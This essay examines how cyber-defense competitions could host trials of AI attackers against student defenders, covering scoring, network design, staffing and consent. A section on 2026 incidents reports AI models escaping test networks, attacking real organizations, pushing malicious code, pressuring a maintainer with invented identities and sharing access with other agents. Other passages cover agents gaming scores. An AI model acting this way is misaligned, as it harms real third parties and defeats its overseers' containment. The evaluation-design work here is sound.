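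Red team penalties are harder to use. Under the Northeast region's cap, two attackers who both reach the limit look equally strong even if one took over twice as many machines. A larger problem is that attackers often have to file a report on each break-in, so comparing a person's count with an AI agent's would largely measure how fast each writes reports. A person who needs 20 minutes to document a finding can file at most 18 in a six-hour day, and only by doing nothing else. An agent that needs one minute could file 18 in 18 minutes and have the rest of the day for attacks.

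OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of a 2026 contest at DEF CON, encourages AI tools but allows organizers to slow down or disqualify accounts that make automated bulk submissions. Organizers of a trial could go further and stop counting submissions, using the attacker's reports only to explain what the machines' logs show.

### Why uptime has to stay in

Order of the Overflow dropped uptime scoring because players complained about hidden tests, and it tested patches in advance instead. Uptime scoring can also discourage sensible defenses. Price and colleagues found that most teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge final avoided filters that block attacks, and some teams later said they could not predict how many points they would lose from the resulting slowdown.

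If a trial doesn't score uptime, a defender can win by shutting systems down. Price and colleagues point out that a perfectly secure program is trivial to make, because it only has to do nothing. Suppose a blue team disconnects the order database five minutes after the start and leaves it off for eight hours. The AI attacker never reaches it, and a trial that counted only stolen data would record a perfect defense. The uptime record would show that customers could place orders for about 1% of the day.

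The Cyber Grand Challenge multiplied each team's availability score by its security score, so a team with no working service got zero however secure its program was. This rightly encourages defenders to keep services running while they secure them. When reporting a trial's results, though, organizers should give the two figures separately, because "the attacker reached one of four targets and the shop worked 70% of the time" is more informative than a single combined score.

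Downtime alone is also a poor measure of the attacker. In one match in *Cybersecurity AI*, neither side broke in or patched anything, yet the two teams earned only 0 and 40 of the 200 points available for uptime. Treating lost uptime as damage from the attack would have given both attackers high scores even though neither got in.

A quiet period before the attack would help with this. If a blue team keeps its services working 92% of the time before the attack starts and 70% afterward, organizers have about 22 percentage points of added downtime to explain. They can then use the logs to separate services the attacker broke from those the defenders switched off in response. Both kinds of outage result from the attack and hurt the business, but the attacker directly caused only the first.

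Automated checks also miss problems that people notice. At Iowa State, volunteers test all of each team's services two to four times during the event, and a team loses points if the volunteers' files have vanished because it restored an old copy of a server. The volunteers' checks and the automated checks, which run every five minutes, each count for 20% of the score.

Injects belong in a trial because they force defenders to keep changing the network, but their scores mostly measure writing and organization. It would be more useful to record whether the team finished each task and whether the attacker used an account or connection the team had opened for that task.

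### Did the blue team notice?

Incident reports can provide evidence of detection, but scorers need to measure both the share of intrusions found and the share of reports that are correct. Suppose an AI attacker carries out ten intrusions and the blue team files 15 reports. Six correctly describe six different intrusions, and the other nine are false. The team found 60% of the intrusions, but only 40% of its reports were correct.

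Both figures matter because a team that reported every login as an attack might find all ten intrusions, making the AI attacker look clumsy when it had in fact gone unnoticed. The nine false reports also take time to investigate. Iannacone and Bridges describe an early evaluation of intrusion detectors in which researchers counted false alarms per day for this reason. The researchers considered a detector almost unusable if it raised more than a few hundred a day, even if it found most attacks.

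False reports therefore have to carry a penalty, as they can in the Northeast. NECCDL warns students there against filing "bogus incidents", such as reports that mistake the organizers' service checker for an attacker. It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be.

AIxCC's penalty for inaccurate submissions was lenient. According to its *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), organizers multiplied a system's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. The blue team's six correct and nine false reports would give an r of 0.4 and a multiplier of about 0.87. If each correct report were worth one point, the team would score 5.2 points instead of 6, so all nine false reports together would cancel less than one correct report.

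The formula can even reward guessing. A team with six correct reports and no false ones would have 6 points. If it then filed ten wild guesses and one happened to be right, it would have seven correct reports out of 16 and a multiplier of 0.90, for a total of 6.3. (AIxCC designed the formula for software flaws, and it was only one of the contest's penalties.)

AIxCC was much harsher on systems that matched a flaw with the wrong patch, taking away as many points as a correct match would have earned. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, says its accuracy in these matches set it apart from the competition. But under that rule, the blue team with six correct and nine false reports would score minus 3 points, and students might not report anything they were less than 50% sure of. In a company, even a one-in-three chance that an attacker has reached the customer database is well worth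 reporting.

A penalty of half a point for each wrong report would be a reasonable start. The blue team would get 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points, and a team that made ten wild guesses and got one right would lose 3.5. Filing a report would raise the team's expected score whenever the report was more than one-third likely to be right. Organizers could also let defenders note weaker suspicions in a private log that carries no points. They could then see when a defender first became uneasy, which may be an hour before the team finishes a formal report.

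A trial should record detection times separately, because Iowa State's teams may file an intrusion summary every two hours, and the summaries alone may not show whether a team noticed an attack after five minutes or a hundred. Some scoring systems give more credit for early detection. Iannacone and Bridges describe one for infected computers in which a detection at the very beginning counts twice as much as one near the end. For a trial, publishing the delay for each intrusion would be simpler and would let readers decide how much an hour matters.

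Trial organizers also have to define an intrusion. Suppose five of the ten intrusions in the example were logins to five machines with the same stolen password, and five of the team's six correct reports were about those logins. If organizers count each password or flaw once, there were only six intrusions and the team found two, so its detection rate falls from 60% to 33% for the same activity. The system for infected computers counts machines instead of connections, because some malicious programs connect far more often than others while doing much the same thing. Organizers could count either methods or machines, as long as they decide before the trial and apply the same rule to the human red team.

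Defenders can notice an attack without understanding it. At Iowa State, a team can recover up to 50 of the 100 points for a lost flag by explaining how the attackers got in and how the team will prevent a repeat. The red team marks these explanations because it knows what it did. In a trial, an AI attacker should not mark them, because it may benefit from giving a low mark and its account of its own actions may be wrong. A neutral judge could instead check each explanation against the logs.

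The rebate for recovered flags that Georgia Tech describes is easier to check than incident reports, but it has the same weakness if wrong claims carry no penalty. If the organizers plant 100 flags and an attacker steals 30, a team that can read its own flags could claim all 100 and collect 30 rebates without looking at any traffic. A penalty for each of the 70 wrong claims would remove the incentive to do this.

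CyberForce separates detection from prevention. Its red team begins with access to certain machines, and students can earn 1,000 points by investigating and reporting attacks on those machines. Students may not block connections to them, and can lose points for changes that interfere with the red team. A trial with this rule would give every blue team a live intruder to find, however good its defenses were, but it could not show whether the team could have removed the intruder.

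### Gaming the score

Students under pressure look for ways to earn points without doing the work. tirefire has published a catalogue of 18 such shortcuts in CCDC, with countermeasures for each. The catalogue applies Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

Teams can use several shortcuts to pass the service checks. A team may replace the web shop with a saved copy of its pages, which load normally although nobody can buy anything. Another may work out which visits come from the scoring engine and respond properly only to those, or turn a service on only when it expects a check. An AI attacker facing such a team would find very little to attack, so its poor result would not be a good measure of its skill.

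Organizers can make the checks imitate customers, for example by logging in, submitting an order and confirming that it arrived. They can run checks at random times and from addresses in the same range as the attackers', so that blocking by address no longer works. But more complicated checks fail more often for innocent reasons, and human testers can cover only a sample.

A team can restore a server from an old copy every hour and erase an intruder's access without ever noticing the intruder. CyberForce deducts 150 points for returning a machine to its original state and limits how often teams can restore their own copies. tirefire also suggests adding new emails and purchases to the services during the event, so that a team that restores an old copy loses its customers' data. This is a better deterrent because a real company would suffer the same loss.

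Some strict measures are legitimate. tirefire suggests asking whether a competent team would make the change at a comparable company, and whether people could still do their work afterward. Removing an outdated file-sharing protocol passes this test, but removing the browser and email from an office computer does not. CyberForce's ban on blocking individual addresses is too restrictive for a trial, because companies do block attackers' addresses. Under the ban, an AI attacker would keep a route into the network that it might lose in practice.

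Attackers exploit scoring too. In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, one team designed attacks that trapped a rival's program in an endless loop, which slowed the rival's services and lowered its score. Even an AI attacker whose task was to steal data quietly could do something similar if downtime earned it points. It could also attack the scoring system, which may hold every flag. AIxCC banned attacks on its infrastructure and any attempt to exploit the scoring, but its organizers admitted they could not rule out loopholes.

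No organizer seems to have published a case of an AI entrant deliberately faking a service in a CCDC. Still, there is good reason to expect AI attackers and AI-assisted defenders to find these shortcuts. An agent whose goal is a score has the same incentive as a student, and it can try many more approaches in an hour. It can also generate text with almost no effort, as the huge number of inject answers from Claude in 2026 showed. An agent may also exploit a rule without intending to cheat, for example if it learns that restoring a server clears an alarm and keeps doing it.

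Organizers can reduce the temptation by giving the AI attacker a goal such as reaching the order database and leaving points out of its instructions. They should also keep the scoring system on a separate network. The defenders need a score they can see and understand, since they have to weigh security against keeping services running. This score can differ from the result the organizers publish about the attacker.

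## Which parts of the network design carry over?

An AI attacker's score is hard to interpret unless we know what kind of network it faced. An attacker that reaches an order database in 15 minutes may have done something remarkable, or it may have used a password that the organizers printed in a handbook. Competitions use three main kinds of network, and a break-in would mean something different on each.

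| Network | Time to prepare | Closest real case | What a break-in would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited (CCDC) | little or none | a company that has just taken over a neglected network | speed and knowledge of common mistakes |
| Hardened beforehand (Iowa State, CyberForce) | up to about a month | a small organization with old systems and careful staff | ability to get past deliberate defenses |
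| Identical custom services (attack-defense finals) | none | a company that writes its own software | ability to find new flaws |

The break-in is the least informative part of a trial on an inherited network. At the 2026 national final, the crew that included Qweary took control of the central account system within 15 minutes by using a flaw that had been public for years. An AI attacker that did the same would have shown only that it was quick and knew about old flaws. A failure would be more revealing, because human attackers almost always succeed at this step. The rest of the two days would also show more, because an AI attacker would have to explore the network, decide what matters, and keep its access while students try to remove it. Qweary's crew went on to find records of 165 employees, $156 million in financial transactions, the controls of a simulated water treatment plant, and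 a hidden part of the network.

Iowa State students receive their machines before the attack, and the university's *Competition Rules* let them work remotely at any hour until it begins and ask anyone for help. In the university's *ICDC 2025 Scenario* (2025), each team secures six machines for a fictional 3D printing company. Some have gone a long time without updates, and there are rumors about a former IT employee. Students may change the company's application code, but they may not move a server to a new major version of its operating system. A hospital with old equipment can face a similar restriction. An AI attacker that got in would have beaten people who had time to prepare but could not replace their old systems. That would be stronger evidence than a CCDC break-in, although an attacker has few places to hide on a network of six machines.

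CyberForce also gives students time with their machines, about a month under the Department of Energy's *Blue Team Rules and Scoring* (2018). It has also combined attacks from outside with attacks that start inside. *Looking Back on Cyberforce 2021*, by a former competitor, an00brektn, describes how the attackers spent an hour or two trying to break in, then asked the students to let them in, which the students had to do. Two years later, the organizers used one method on each half of the network, according to an00brektn's *I didn't win a national cyber competition, here's why*. Dividing the network this way would suit a trial because it gives separate results for breaking in and for what happens afterward. The organizers would have to keep an attacker who starts inside one half from crossing into the other.

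An attack-defense final tests a narrower skill, finding new flaws in unfamiliar software, which matters to a bank whose own programmers wrote its customer website. But the organizers planted the flaws, so success in the final does not show how often an AI attacker would find a usable flaw in the bank's website.

### Many copies of one network

The most useful feature to copy is that every team starts with the same network. MACCDC's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) lists among its goals testing all teams under "exact" hardware, software and operating system configurations. With ten identical networks, organizers could have an AI attack five and human crews attack the other five, and any difference in results could not be due to one side's networks starting out easier to break into. CCDC organizers already have most of what this requires, since they must store each machine's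 starting state to sell resets.

The teams' networks are identical only until the defenders change them. At a CCDC where the attack starts at once, all the attackers face nearly the same network. At Iowa State, teams have weeks to prepare, so each team's network is different by the time the attack begins. This preparation makes a break-in more meaningful, but it also makes attackers harder to compare.

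Organizers could partly solve this by letting each blue team secure a network for a few weeks and then making two copies of it. The AI attacker would attack one copy and a human crew would attack the other on a different day, with the same blue team defending both. Half of the blue teams would face the AI first.

In the 2020 DEF CON final, Order of the Overflow went further and separated the attackers from one another. For many services it ran 256 copies for 16 teams, one for each combination of attacker and defender, so one team's attack could not disturb another's. This let the organizers use programs that serve all visitors from a single process, which one team could otherwise have crashed for everyone. Some services could not have separate copies because the teams had to interact on them.

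A trial should give each attacker its own copy of the network, but it should not ask a blue team to defend several copies at once. In an attack-defense final, a team submits one patch, and the organizers can install it on all the copies. On a company network, the defenders respond by hand. With two live copies, they would have to lock the same account twice, and an attack on one copy would warn them about the other.

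The copies also need enough computing power. In Order of the Overflow's first year, one service used so much of it under attack that the infrastructure broke down. The following year, the organizers limited how fast teams could connect. Such a limit would probably slow an AI attacker more than a human crew, because an agent can send far more requests.

Separate copies don't guarantee independent results if the attackers can communicate, and ten runs that share notes provide less evidence than ten independent ones. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

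### What competition networks exaggerate

No published study seems to have compared the flaws in competition networks with those in a sample of company networks. The 2019 CyberForce network had 22 planted flaws on five machines. Organizers may plant that many so that attackers have something to use in a single day of play.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides some accidental evidence about real organizations. During tests, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations (the last part of this section explains how the models reached them). The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that did not require a login. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

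The kinds of flaw that organizers plant therefore exist outside competitions too, and students are not the only defenders who miss intruders. But the flaws are probably much harder to find outside competitions. One of the models scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. We cannot reliably estimate from this how common such flaws are, because Anthropic does not say how closely the model examined each target. The three organizations are also a biased sample, since they are the ones where the attack worked.

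A trial should plant fewer flaws, or none. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours on AISI's hardened network, which had no planted way in, whereas Qweary's crew needed 15 minutes to take the central account system. If an attacker has to search for hours, defenders have a fair chance of noticing, and whether they notice is one of the main things a trial should measure.

Default passwords are easier to fix. The 2025 scenario gives most of its machines the same three-letter default password. The same password appears in Iowa State University's *ISU2 2026* (2026) and *ICDC 2026* (2026), and a model may have learned it in training. Trial organizers should set new passwords and let the blue team change any of them. The organizers could still leave weak passwords on one or two accounts, since real organizations have such accounts.

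Having only new defenders is also unrealistic. NECCDL describes the students in the Northeast as "recently hired", whereas a company's administrators may have run its network for years. A few weeks of preparation would narrow that gap. Iowa State also requires each team to submit a description of its network, with diagrams, before the attack. In a trial, organizers could compare the description with the attacker's route. If the attacker hid on a machine missing from the diagram, the defenders did not know their own network, which is a different failure from ignoring an alert.

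Competition networks also have too little normal activity. The fictional company at the 2026 national final had records of 165 employees, but a few volunteers can't reproduce the logins, file use and forgotten passwords of 165 people. An intruder's login therefore stands out more than it would in a busy company, which makes the AI attacker's job harder. Organizers could use software to simulate the missing employees and start it during the preparation period, so defenders can learn what normal activity looks like.

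The range of internet addresses is also too small. The Department of Energy admitted in 2018 that its "small-world network" lacked the diversity of the real internet. It therefore penalized teams for blocking addresses, since a block might shut out legitimate users. Iowa State bans blocking addresses by hand because it considers this unrealistic and ineffective in practice. A trial could allow blocking if its customers and attackers used many addresses from the same ranges. A careless block would then lose the business some customers, and the attacker could move to another address.

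The attacks in these competitions last hours, while real intruders can take weeks. Even in two days, an attacker can benefit from waiting. Qweary kept one way of returning to the network in reserve overnight, and it worked on the second day because the students had never finished the password reset that would have disabled it. CyberForce may offer an easy way to lengthen an attack. In the Department of Energy's *2026 CyberForce Competition Scenario* (2026), the students' fictional contract lasts from October 26 to November 14. Trial organizers could use a similar schedule and let the attacker in halfway through. An AI attacker could easily wait for days, but the human crew would have to commit to the same number of days, and volunteers may not have the time.

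### Physical and industrial equipment

At the 2025 and 2026 Western regionals, Claude's blue teams did not have some of the physical devices that the student teams had, because Claude's setup did not support the connections. An AI attacker would have less trouble with such devices, because it could reach one, such as a camera, through the blue team's network, as any remote intruder would.

The AI attacker would still miss some opportunities that people in the room have. According to Qweary, the attacker who got into every team's router at the 2026 Western regional did it wirelessly, with several antennas. Iowa State sometimes lets attackers into the competition area while the students are away. If the human crew in a trial could use such methods and the AI attacker could not, their results would not be comparable.

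Real equipment can also break. In 2018 the Department of Energy gave each CyberForce team a physical control device and warned that changing the device's logic could damage the attached model, perhaps too badly to repair during the event. If one of ten networks lost its pump that way, it would no longer match the other nine.

Software can replace much of this equipment. Iowa State's 2025 network had a virtual 3D printer, and attackers could "burn down the factory" by setting the printer's nozzle to 500 degrees Celsius. One machine in the ICDC 2026 scenario represents a city's ticket readers. Organizers can copy and reset simulated equipment as easily as a mail server, but a simulation may accept a command that a real machine's safety cutoff would block.

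*CISS 2026* (Singapore University of Technology and Design, 2026) describes a Singaporean contest that uses both physical industrial systems and digital twins, which are software models of such systems. Finalists get four hours of live access. A trial could similarly use simulated equipment on all its networks and then repeat the attacker's successful commands on one real machine. It should also keep the industrial equipment behind an ordinary office network. On the podcast Simply ICS Cyber, a CyberForce coach discusses a drilling platform that had both office and industrial systems. This setup lets organizers see whether an attacker crosses from one to the other.

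### How models got out of test networks in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). That escape relied on a previously unknown flaw, but in the other incidents disclosed that summer, the models already had internet access.

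Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, attacked the real one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI reports that a similar coincidence led one of its models to break into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic has since counted a fourth incident, also in tests built by Irregular.

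AISI deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. One agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but he refused. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28.

CCDC's internet rules would not have prevented any of this. NCCDC monitors what students do online and threatens disqualification for attacks outside their own network. Iowa State tells its red team that attacks may not leave the simulated internet, although the machines can reach the real one through a proxy. These rules only work if competitors have something to lose by attacking beyond the exercise and can tell where it ends, but several of the models explained away evidence that their targets were real.

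An AI attacker needs almost the opposite of the network access students get. It needs a constant connection to its model, which usually runs in a data center, while NCCDC bans student-written tools that depend on outside computing. It should have no other internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends this arrangement. It also recommends that evaluators confirm the isolation before every evaluation and have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision.

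That advice is for tests without human defenders, who create another way out of the network. Students need to look up instructions and download updates, but if a machine they are defending can reach the internet, so can an attacker who takes it over. Organizers therefore have to seal off the defenders' network as well as the attacker's. They could store copies of updates inside the defenders' network and provide separate computers, with no connection to the competition network, for reading public websites. The 2026 national final would have been harder to seal because, according to The Star, students across the country connected to a network in San Antonio.

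Live defenders cause a second problem, because a successful defense can put the target out of reach, which is when agents are most likely to leave the test. Anthropic advises evaluators to check that a challenge is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target often look for other routes. AISI likewise found that in some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. The organizers should tell the AI attacker that it may stop and report that the defenders have locked it out, and count that as a valid result.

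Instructions to the AI attacker have to state its limits accurately. Anthropic recommends telling a model that it should not use the internet rather than that it can't, because a false claim may lead it to treat real systems as part of the simulation. The fictional company's name should not match any real website.

Someone also has to watch the attack as it happens. Anthropic now uses a program that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a trial, ending the task over a false alarm would waste a whole blue team's day, so it may be better to pause the attacker while a person checks. The organizers would then have to subtract the pause from the attacker's time and from the time the defenders took to notice the attack.

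## Can competitors and volunteers staff the trials?

A trial needs people to defend the network and people to run the event. CCDC students and volunteers already do both every year for little or no pay, so they are obvious candidates. How useful they would be depends on which real defenders they resemble.

### Whom the players represent

A CCDC team most resembles the newly hired technical staff of a small company. Its members are full-time students, and NCCDC allows at most two graduate students per team and five seasons per student. Their skills are uneven. At the 2026 national final, the students Qweary faced built firewalls that frustrated several experienced attackers. But one student had also set up a hidden administrator account and left its password in a machine's command history. Qweary found the password, and the red team used the account for the rest of the event.

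In some ways students have an easier job than a company's staff. They know an attack is coming and roughly when. At the 2025 Western regional, eight students defended about 39 machines, or about five each, and few companies could afford that many defenders per machine.

DEF CON finalists are much stronger hackers, but they have a different kind of experience. SRLabs describes a team of 30 or more players, some of them remote, with a chat channel for each challenge and shared notes on how to attack it. Such a team could stand in for the security researchers at a software company. Little in the final resembles watching an office network for a suspicious login, so these players may not be equally good at that.

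A company's own staff know what normal activity on their network looks like. They can also call the manufacturer, hire specialists or move a service to another machine. NCCDC rules forbid private outside help, and students need permission to move a scored service. But a company's staff may have to wake a manager for approval before they disconnect something that earns money.

| | CCDC team | DEF CON finalists | Company security staff |
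|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | a few seasons of competition | often years of finding flaws | varies, often years on the job |
| Tools | free or published in advance | private software for attack and traffic analysis | commercial products adjusted to the network |
| Knowledge of the network | hours, sometimes a rehearsal | none of the new services | months or years |
| Freedom to act | broad, but no outside help | mostly limited to patches | broad, but may need approval |

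### What makes a student team good

Researchers have studied CCDC teams for years, mostly at the Mid-Atlantic regional. In 2016 students there wore badges that detected when two of them were face to face. The US Army Research Laboratory reports in *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018) that teams with less contact usually scored higher. The laboratory attributes this to members of good teams having divided up the work and already knowing what to do. That is plausible, but being in trouble may also make a team talk more. The badges did not detect conversations over chat.

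The link between contact and performance also depends on what is being scored. *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues, 2018) revisited the 2016 results and found that less contact went with better uptime and incident reports, but more contact went with better scores on injects. Leadership also had mixed effects, as teams did better on incident reports when the captain gave orders and on injects when members decided together.

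The same researchers studied the 2017 event, which had eight teams and 64 students. An observer in each room rated the team daily from 1 to 7 on 13 statements about teamwork. Afterward, the students listed their skills and years of experience. The researchers then tested whether collaboration, experience and the number of different roles on a team predicted its scores for services, injects, incident reports and losses to the red team.

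When all three factors were considered together, a wider range of roles predicted better uptime, and more experience predicted better incident reports. None of the factors clearly predicted how well a team held off the red team, the result that trial organizers would most want to predict.

Eight teams are too few for much confidence in these results. The researchers generally accepted a factor if less than 10% of the plausible values for its effect were zero or in the opposite direction. Three factors and four scores make 12 possible relationships. If none of them were real, two or three would still pass by chance. Two passed, and the researchers also accepted a third that narrowly missed, at 10.2%. The observers may also have been biased, because a large screen near the teams showed the service scores during play. An observer who knew that a team was winning might have rated its teamwork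 more generously.

The researchers' skill groups were not a reliable guide to results either. The researchers sorted seven of the teams by skills into novice, proficient and expert groups, which averaged 1.45, 3.2 and 3.4 years of experience. One of the three expert teams was number 2, apparently the second-lowest scorer, since the teams appear to be numbered from lowest overall score to highest.

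A later study, *Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions*, found that experience strongly predicted uptime, inject scores and defense against the red team. Practice in simulated networks was also associated with better performance. These results deserve more weight than the 2017 finding because they draw on five events, the national final and four regionals. However, experienced teams may also come from universities with better coaching and more money.

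A trial should record each defending team's experience and balance it between the AI and human attackers. If the AI attacked the teams with a year and a half of experience and the human crews attacked those with more than three years, the AI would look stronger than it was.

### How much better are professionals?

Nobody seems to have published a test in which students and professionals defended the same network against the same attacker. The closest comparison is a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Silva, Emmanuel and colleagues. *Measuring Expert and Novice Performance Within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* describes two pilot studies with novice and professional teams in a training game. The researchers recorded eye movements, brain activity and what people did on their computers to develop ways to measure how experts and novices differ, and they describe their findings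 as preliminary. Buchler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which university seniors were harder targets than freshmen, but both groups were students.

The evidence suggests that experience helps, but it doesn't show how much a professional team would gain from it. A defender who has spent ten years at a hospital may rely on knowing its systems, and would lose that advantage on a network built for a trial. Professionals on an unfamiliar network might do only a little better than a well-drilled student team. They might even do worse in the first five minutes, because students rehearse that period and professionals rarely face it.

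### What volunteers can offer

A single volunteer-run event brings together about ten teams that have trained for months and badly want to win, along with organizers who know how to build ten copies of a network and keep them running. Assembling all this from nothing would be expensive. NECCDL runs its event in the Northeast with academic volunteers, sponsors and membership fees. The event's moderators could also help with research, since one sits in each room and fills in a survey about the team.

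Hiring professionals instead would be costly. If each charged $1,000 a day, a team of eight would cost $16,000 for two days, and ten teams would cost $160,000, not including the cost of building a network and paying a red team.

The enthusiasm has side effects that a trial would have to control. At the 2026 Western regional, according to Qweary, students offered the attackers cookies, and one team got its locked machines back in a deal that involved squats. Such deals are harmless in a competition, but in a trial they would make a team's recovery look faster than it was, and an AI attacker presumably couldn't make them.

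### What volunteers can't promise

Developers release models all year, but the 2026 CCDC season ran only from the January qualifiers to the national final in late April. A developer with a model ready in May would have to wait eight months or persuade students to give up part of their summer.

The organizers also have no time to spare just before an event. A few weeks before the Western regional, Qweary asked Anthropic to pay for more of the red team's AI use. Anthropic agreed, but the organizers had to set up the logging system while finishing the largest network they had built that year, which caused some friction. A trial would add much more work of this kind.

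Organizers also cannot be sure who will turn up. When Qweary wrote the request, the red team expected about ten members, but about 30 took part. Their equipment varied too. Qweary attacked the Western regional from a cheap laptop with less than 4 gigabytes of memory, which could barely run one terminal and a browser without crashing. For the national final, Qweary revived an old gaming laptop that someone had given away. An AI attacker might outperform a human crew partly because the humans' computers kept freezing. Organizers could lend everyone the same equipment, as Sandia did at CyberForce, and pay attackers to stay at their keyboards.

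People in this community are used to discussing competitions publicly, which makes confidentiality difficult. Qweary published long accounts of both 2026 events within days, including teammates' private chat messages, and a newspaper reporter watched the national red team at work. These accounts are valuable because much of what the public knows about AI in the competitions comes from them. But a developer testing an unreleased model may not want its weaknesses published so quickly. It could ask everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement, but some volunteers would refuse, and students couldn't discuss what they learned with future employers. Asking participants to delay publication, perhaps until the organizers have published their own results, seems a better compromise.

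### Consent to research

NCCDC warns players that it may record and release network activity, and the Northeast regional has them complete release forms at check-in. A trial would also need players' consent to be research subjects, because it would record how individual people reacted, hesitated and made mistakes.

Competitors have consented to being studied before. Before the 2017 Mid-Atlantic event, Buchler and colleagues went through an ethics review and obtained informed consent from all the teams. They promised to record no audio or video and to use no personal information in the evaluations. That promise probably made it easier for the teams to agree, but a trial may need screen recordings to establish when a defender first noticed the attacker.

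Participation can also be much lower. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41 of the 95 players at a university contest agreed to take part, for $10 each. A low rate is a bigger problem in CCDC, where the data describe a whole team. If eight students each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all eight agree is only 43%.

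Students may also find it hard to refuse to join the trial. Their coach has entered them, their teammates want to play, and the company whose model is attacking them may be a sponsor they hope to work for. The Northeast regional includes a recruitment event. Organizers should therefore let a team compete for the title without joining the trial. They should also tell students whether the AI attacker may deceive them, for example by posing as a customer, and explain afterward what it did.

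### Who gets how much AI?

At the 2026 Western regional, each student team received $100 of Claude use, or $12.50 for each of eight students over two days. Qweary describes the AI team's supply as unlimited. The red team was originally going to get $100 in total, and Qweary asked for about $100 per attacker, arguing that comparing AI attack with AI defense would otherwise be lopsided.

Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on the same 17 puzzles as the human players in their 24-hour jeopardy-style contest. The best agent spent about $95 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. The student teams at the Western regional had roughly enough money for one such run, but they had to defend a whole network for a weekend. The models in that study are well behind those of late 2026, so today's agents would probably do better on the same puzzles.

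Organizers could try to make a trial fair by limiting the number of agents, the spending or the time. Spending is a better limit than the number of agents, but equal money doesn't mean equal ability. Tang and colleagues let their best agent spend up to $18 per puzzle over three attempts with one Claude model and up to $45 with a more expensive one. It scored 4,900 with the cheaper model and 4,300 with the other. A developer that runs its own model can also set its own price, so organizers should record the amount of computing as well as what a customer would have paid.

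A trial's time limit also has to cover overnight breaks. Between the two days of the national final, Qweary used another AI tool to improve the attack agents' instructions, based on the first day's records. A few hours are evidently enough to improve how people use a model, even though competitions are too short for anyone to improve the model itself, which is partly why Anthropic likes them. If a trial allows such changes, its second day tests a different attacker from the first. Students are not even allowed to ask their coach for advice overnight.

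Real attackers don't accept limits set by organizers, so a capped AI attacker could make a dangerous model look safe. That is a good reason not to cap the attacker tightly. But real attackers have budgets, and a criminal gang has no reason to spend $50,000 on a break-in that will earn it $20,000. The most useful result would be a record of what the attacker had achieved by the time it had spent $100, $1,000 and $10,000. (This wouldn't show exactly how an attacker with only $100 would behave, since it might have planned differently.)

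The tight limit on the defenders is harder to justify, because a company under attack would be unlikely to stop using an AI assistant after spending $100. If students may use AI, every team should have the same budget, and it should be large enough to last the event.

### When the defenders use AI too

Giving every team the same assistant won't make the teams equally good at using it. In the contest Tang and colleagues studied, chat records from 38 players contained 2,299 messages with the researchers' assistant. Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. Most players had said beforehand that they would work by trial and error, but they most often gave the assistant the whole puzzle.

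They also said they preferred to understand a command before running it. Yet they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions after reviewing them, and typically reported a command's output within 23 seconds. In a puzzle contest, running a bad command mostly wastes time. On a live network, a student who runs commands this quickly could shut down the mail server, and scorers might wrongly attribute the outage to the AI attacker.

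A blue team that works this way is also partly an AI defender. If the AI attacker fails, organizers won't know whether the students or their assistant stopped it unless they keep the chats. Organizers could give assistants to a randomly chosen half of the teams, or require a student to approve every change the assistant proposes, although this does little if the student spends only two seconds on each approval.

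Human help can also make an AI attacker look more capable than it is alone. The developers of the best agent in Tang and colleagues' study later gave it occasional hints and practical help on the five puzzles it had failed. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and moved it into first place. This wasn't a fair contest entry, because the developers knew by then which puzzles needed attention. If an operator helps the AI attacker during a trial, organizers should record every intervention and stop describing the attack as autonomous.

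### What a result against students would support

Suppose an AI attacker reaches the order database on six of ten student networks, and human crews reach it on three of ten under the same conditions. With enough repetitions, this could support the claim that the AI gets further than those crews against student defenders. Students are also good enough for comparing two models, or for learning whether an AI attacker waits, tries another route or gives up when someone locks it out, since defenders don't need ten years of experience to do that.

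The result wouldn't show that the AI could reach the database at 60% of companies. Against professional defenders, the AI might even fall behind the human crews, because experienced staff might spot an attacker as noisy as Qweary's agents in minutes but miss a quieter human one.

An AI that can't beat students probably can't beat professionals either, if the network and the number of defenders are the same. This inference is weaker for a company where two tired analysts cover thousands of machines at 3 a.m., because eight students who expect an attack may protect a small network better than those analysts can protect the company's.

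Trials meant to show how quickly a hospital would notice an intruder, or whether a bank's security staff could remove one, need professional defenders, preferably working with their usual tools. Trials used to justify releasing a model on the grounds that companies can defend themselves against it also need professionals. A few professional teams could defend the same network as the students. If both groups found the same attackers hardest to stop, developers could use students for routine comparisons and reserve professionals for trials that inform release decisions.

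## What would a trial assembled from these parts look like?

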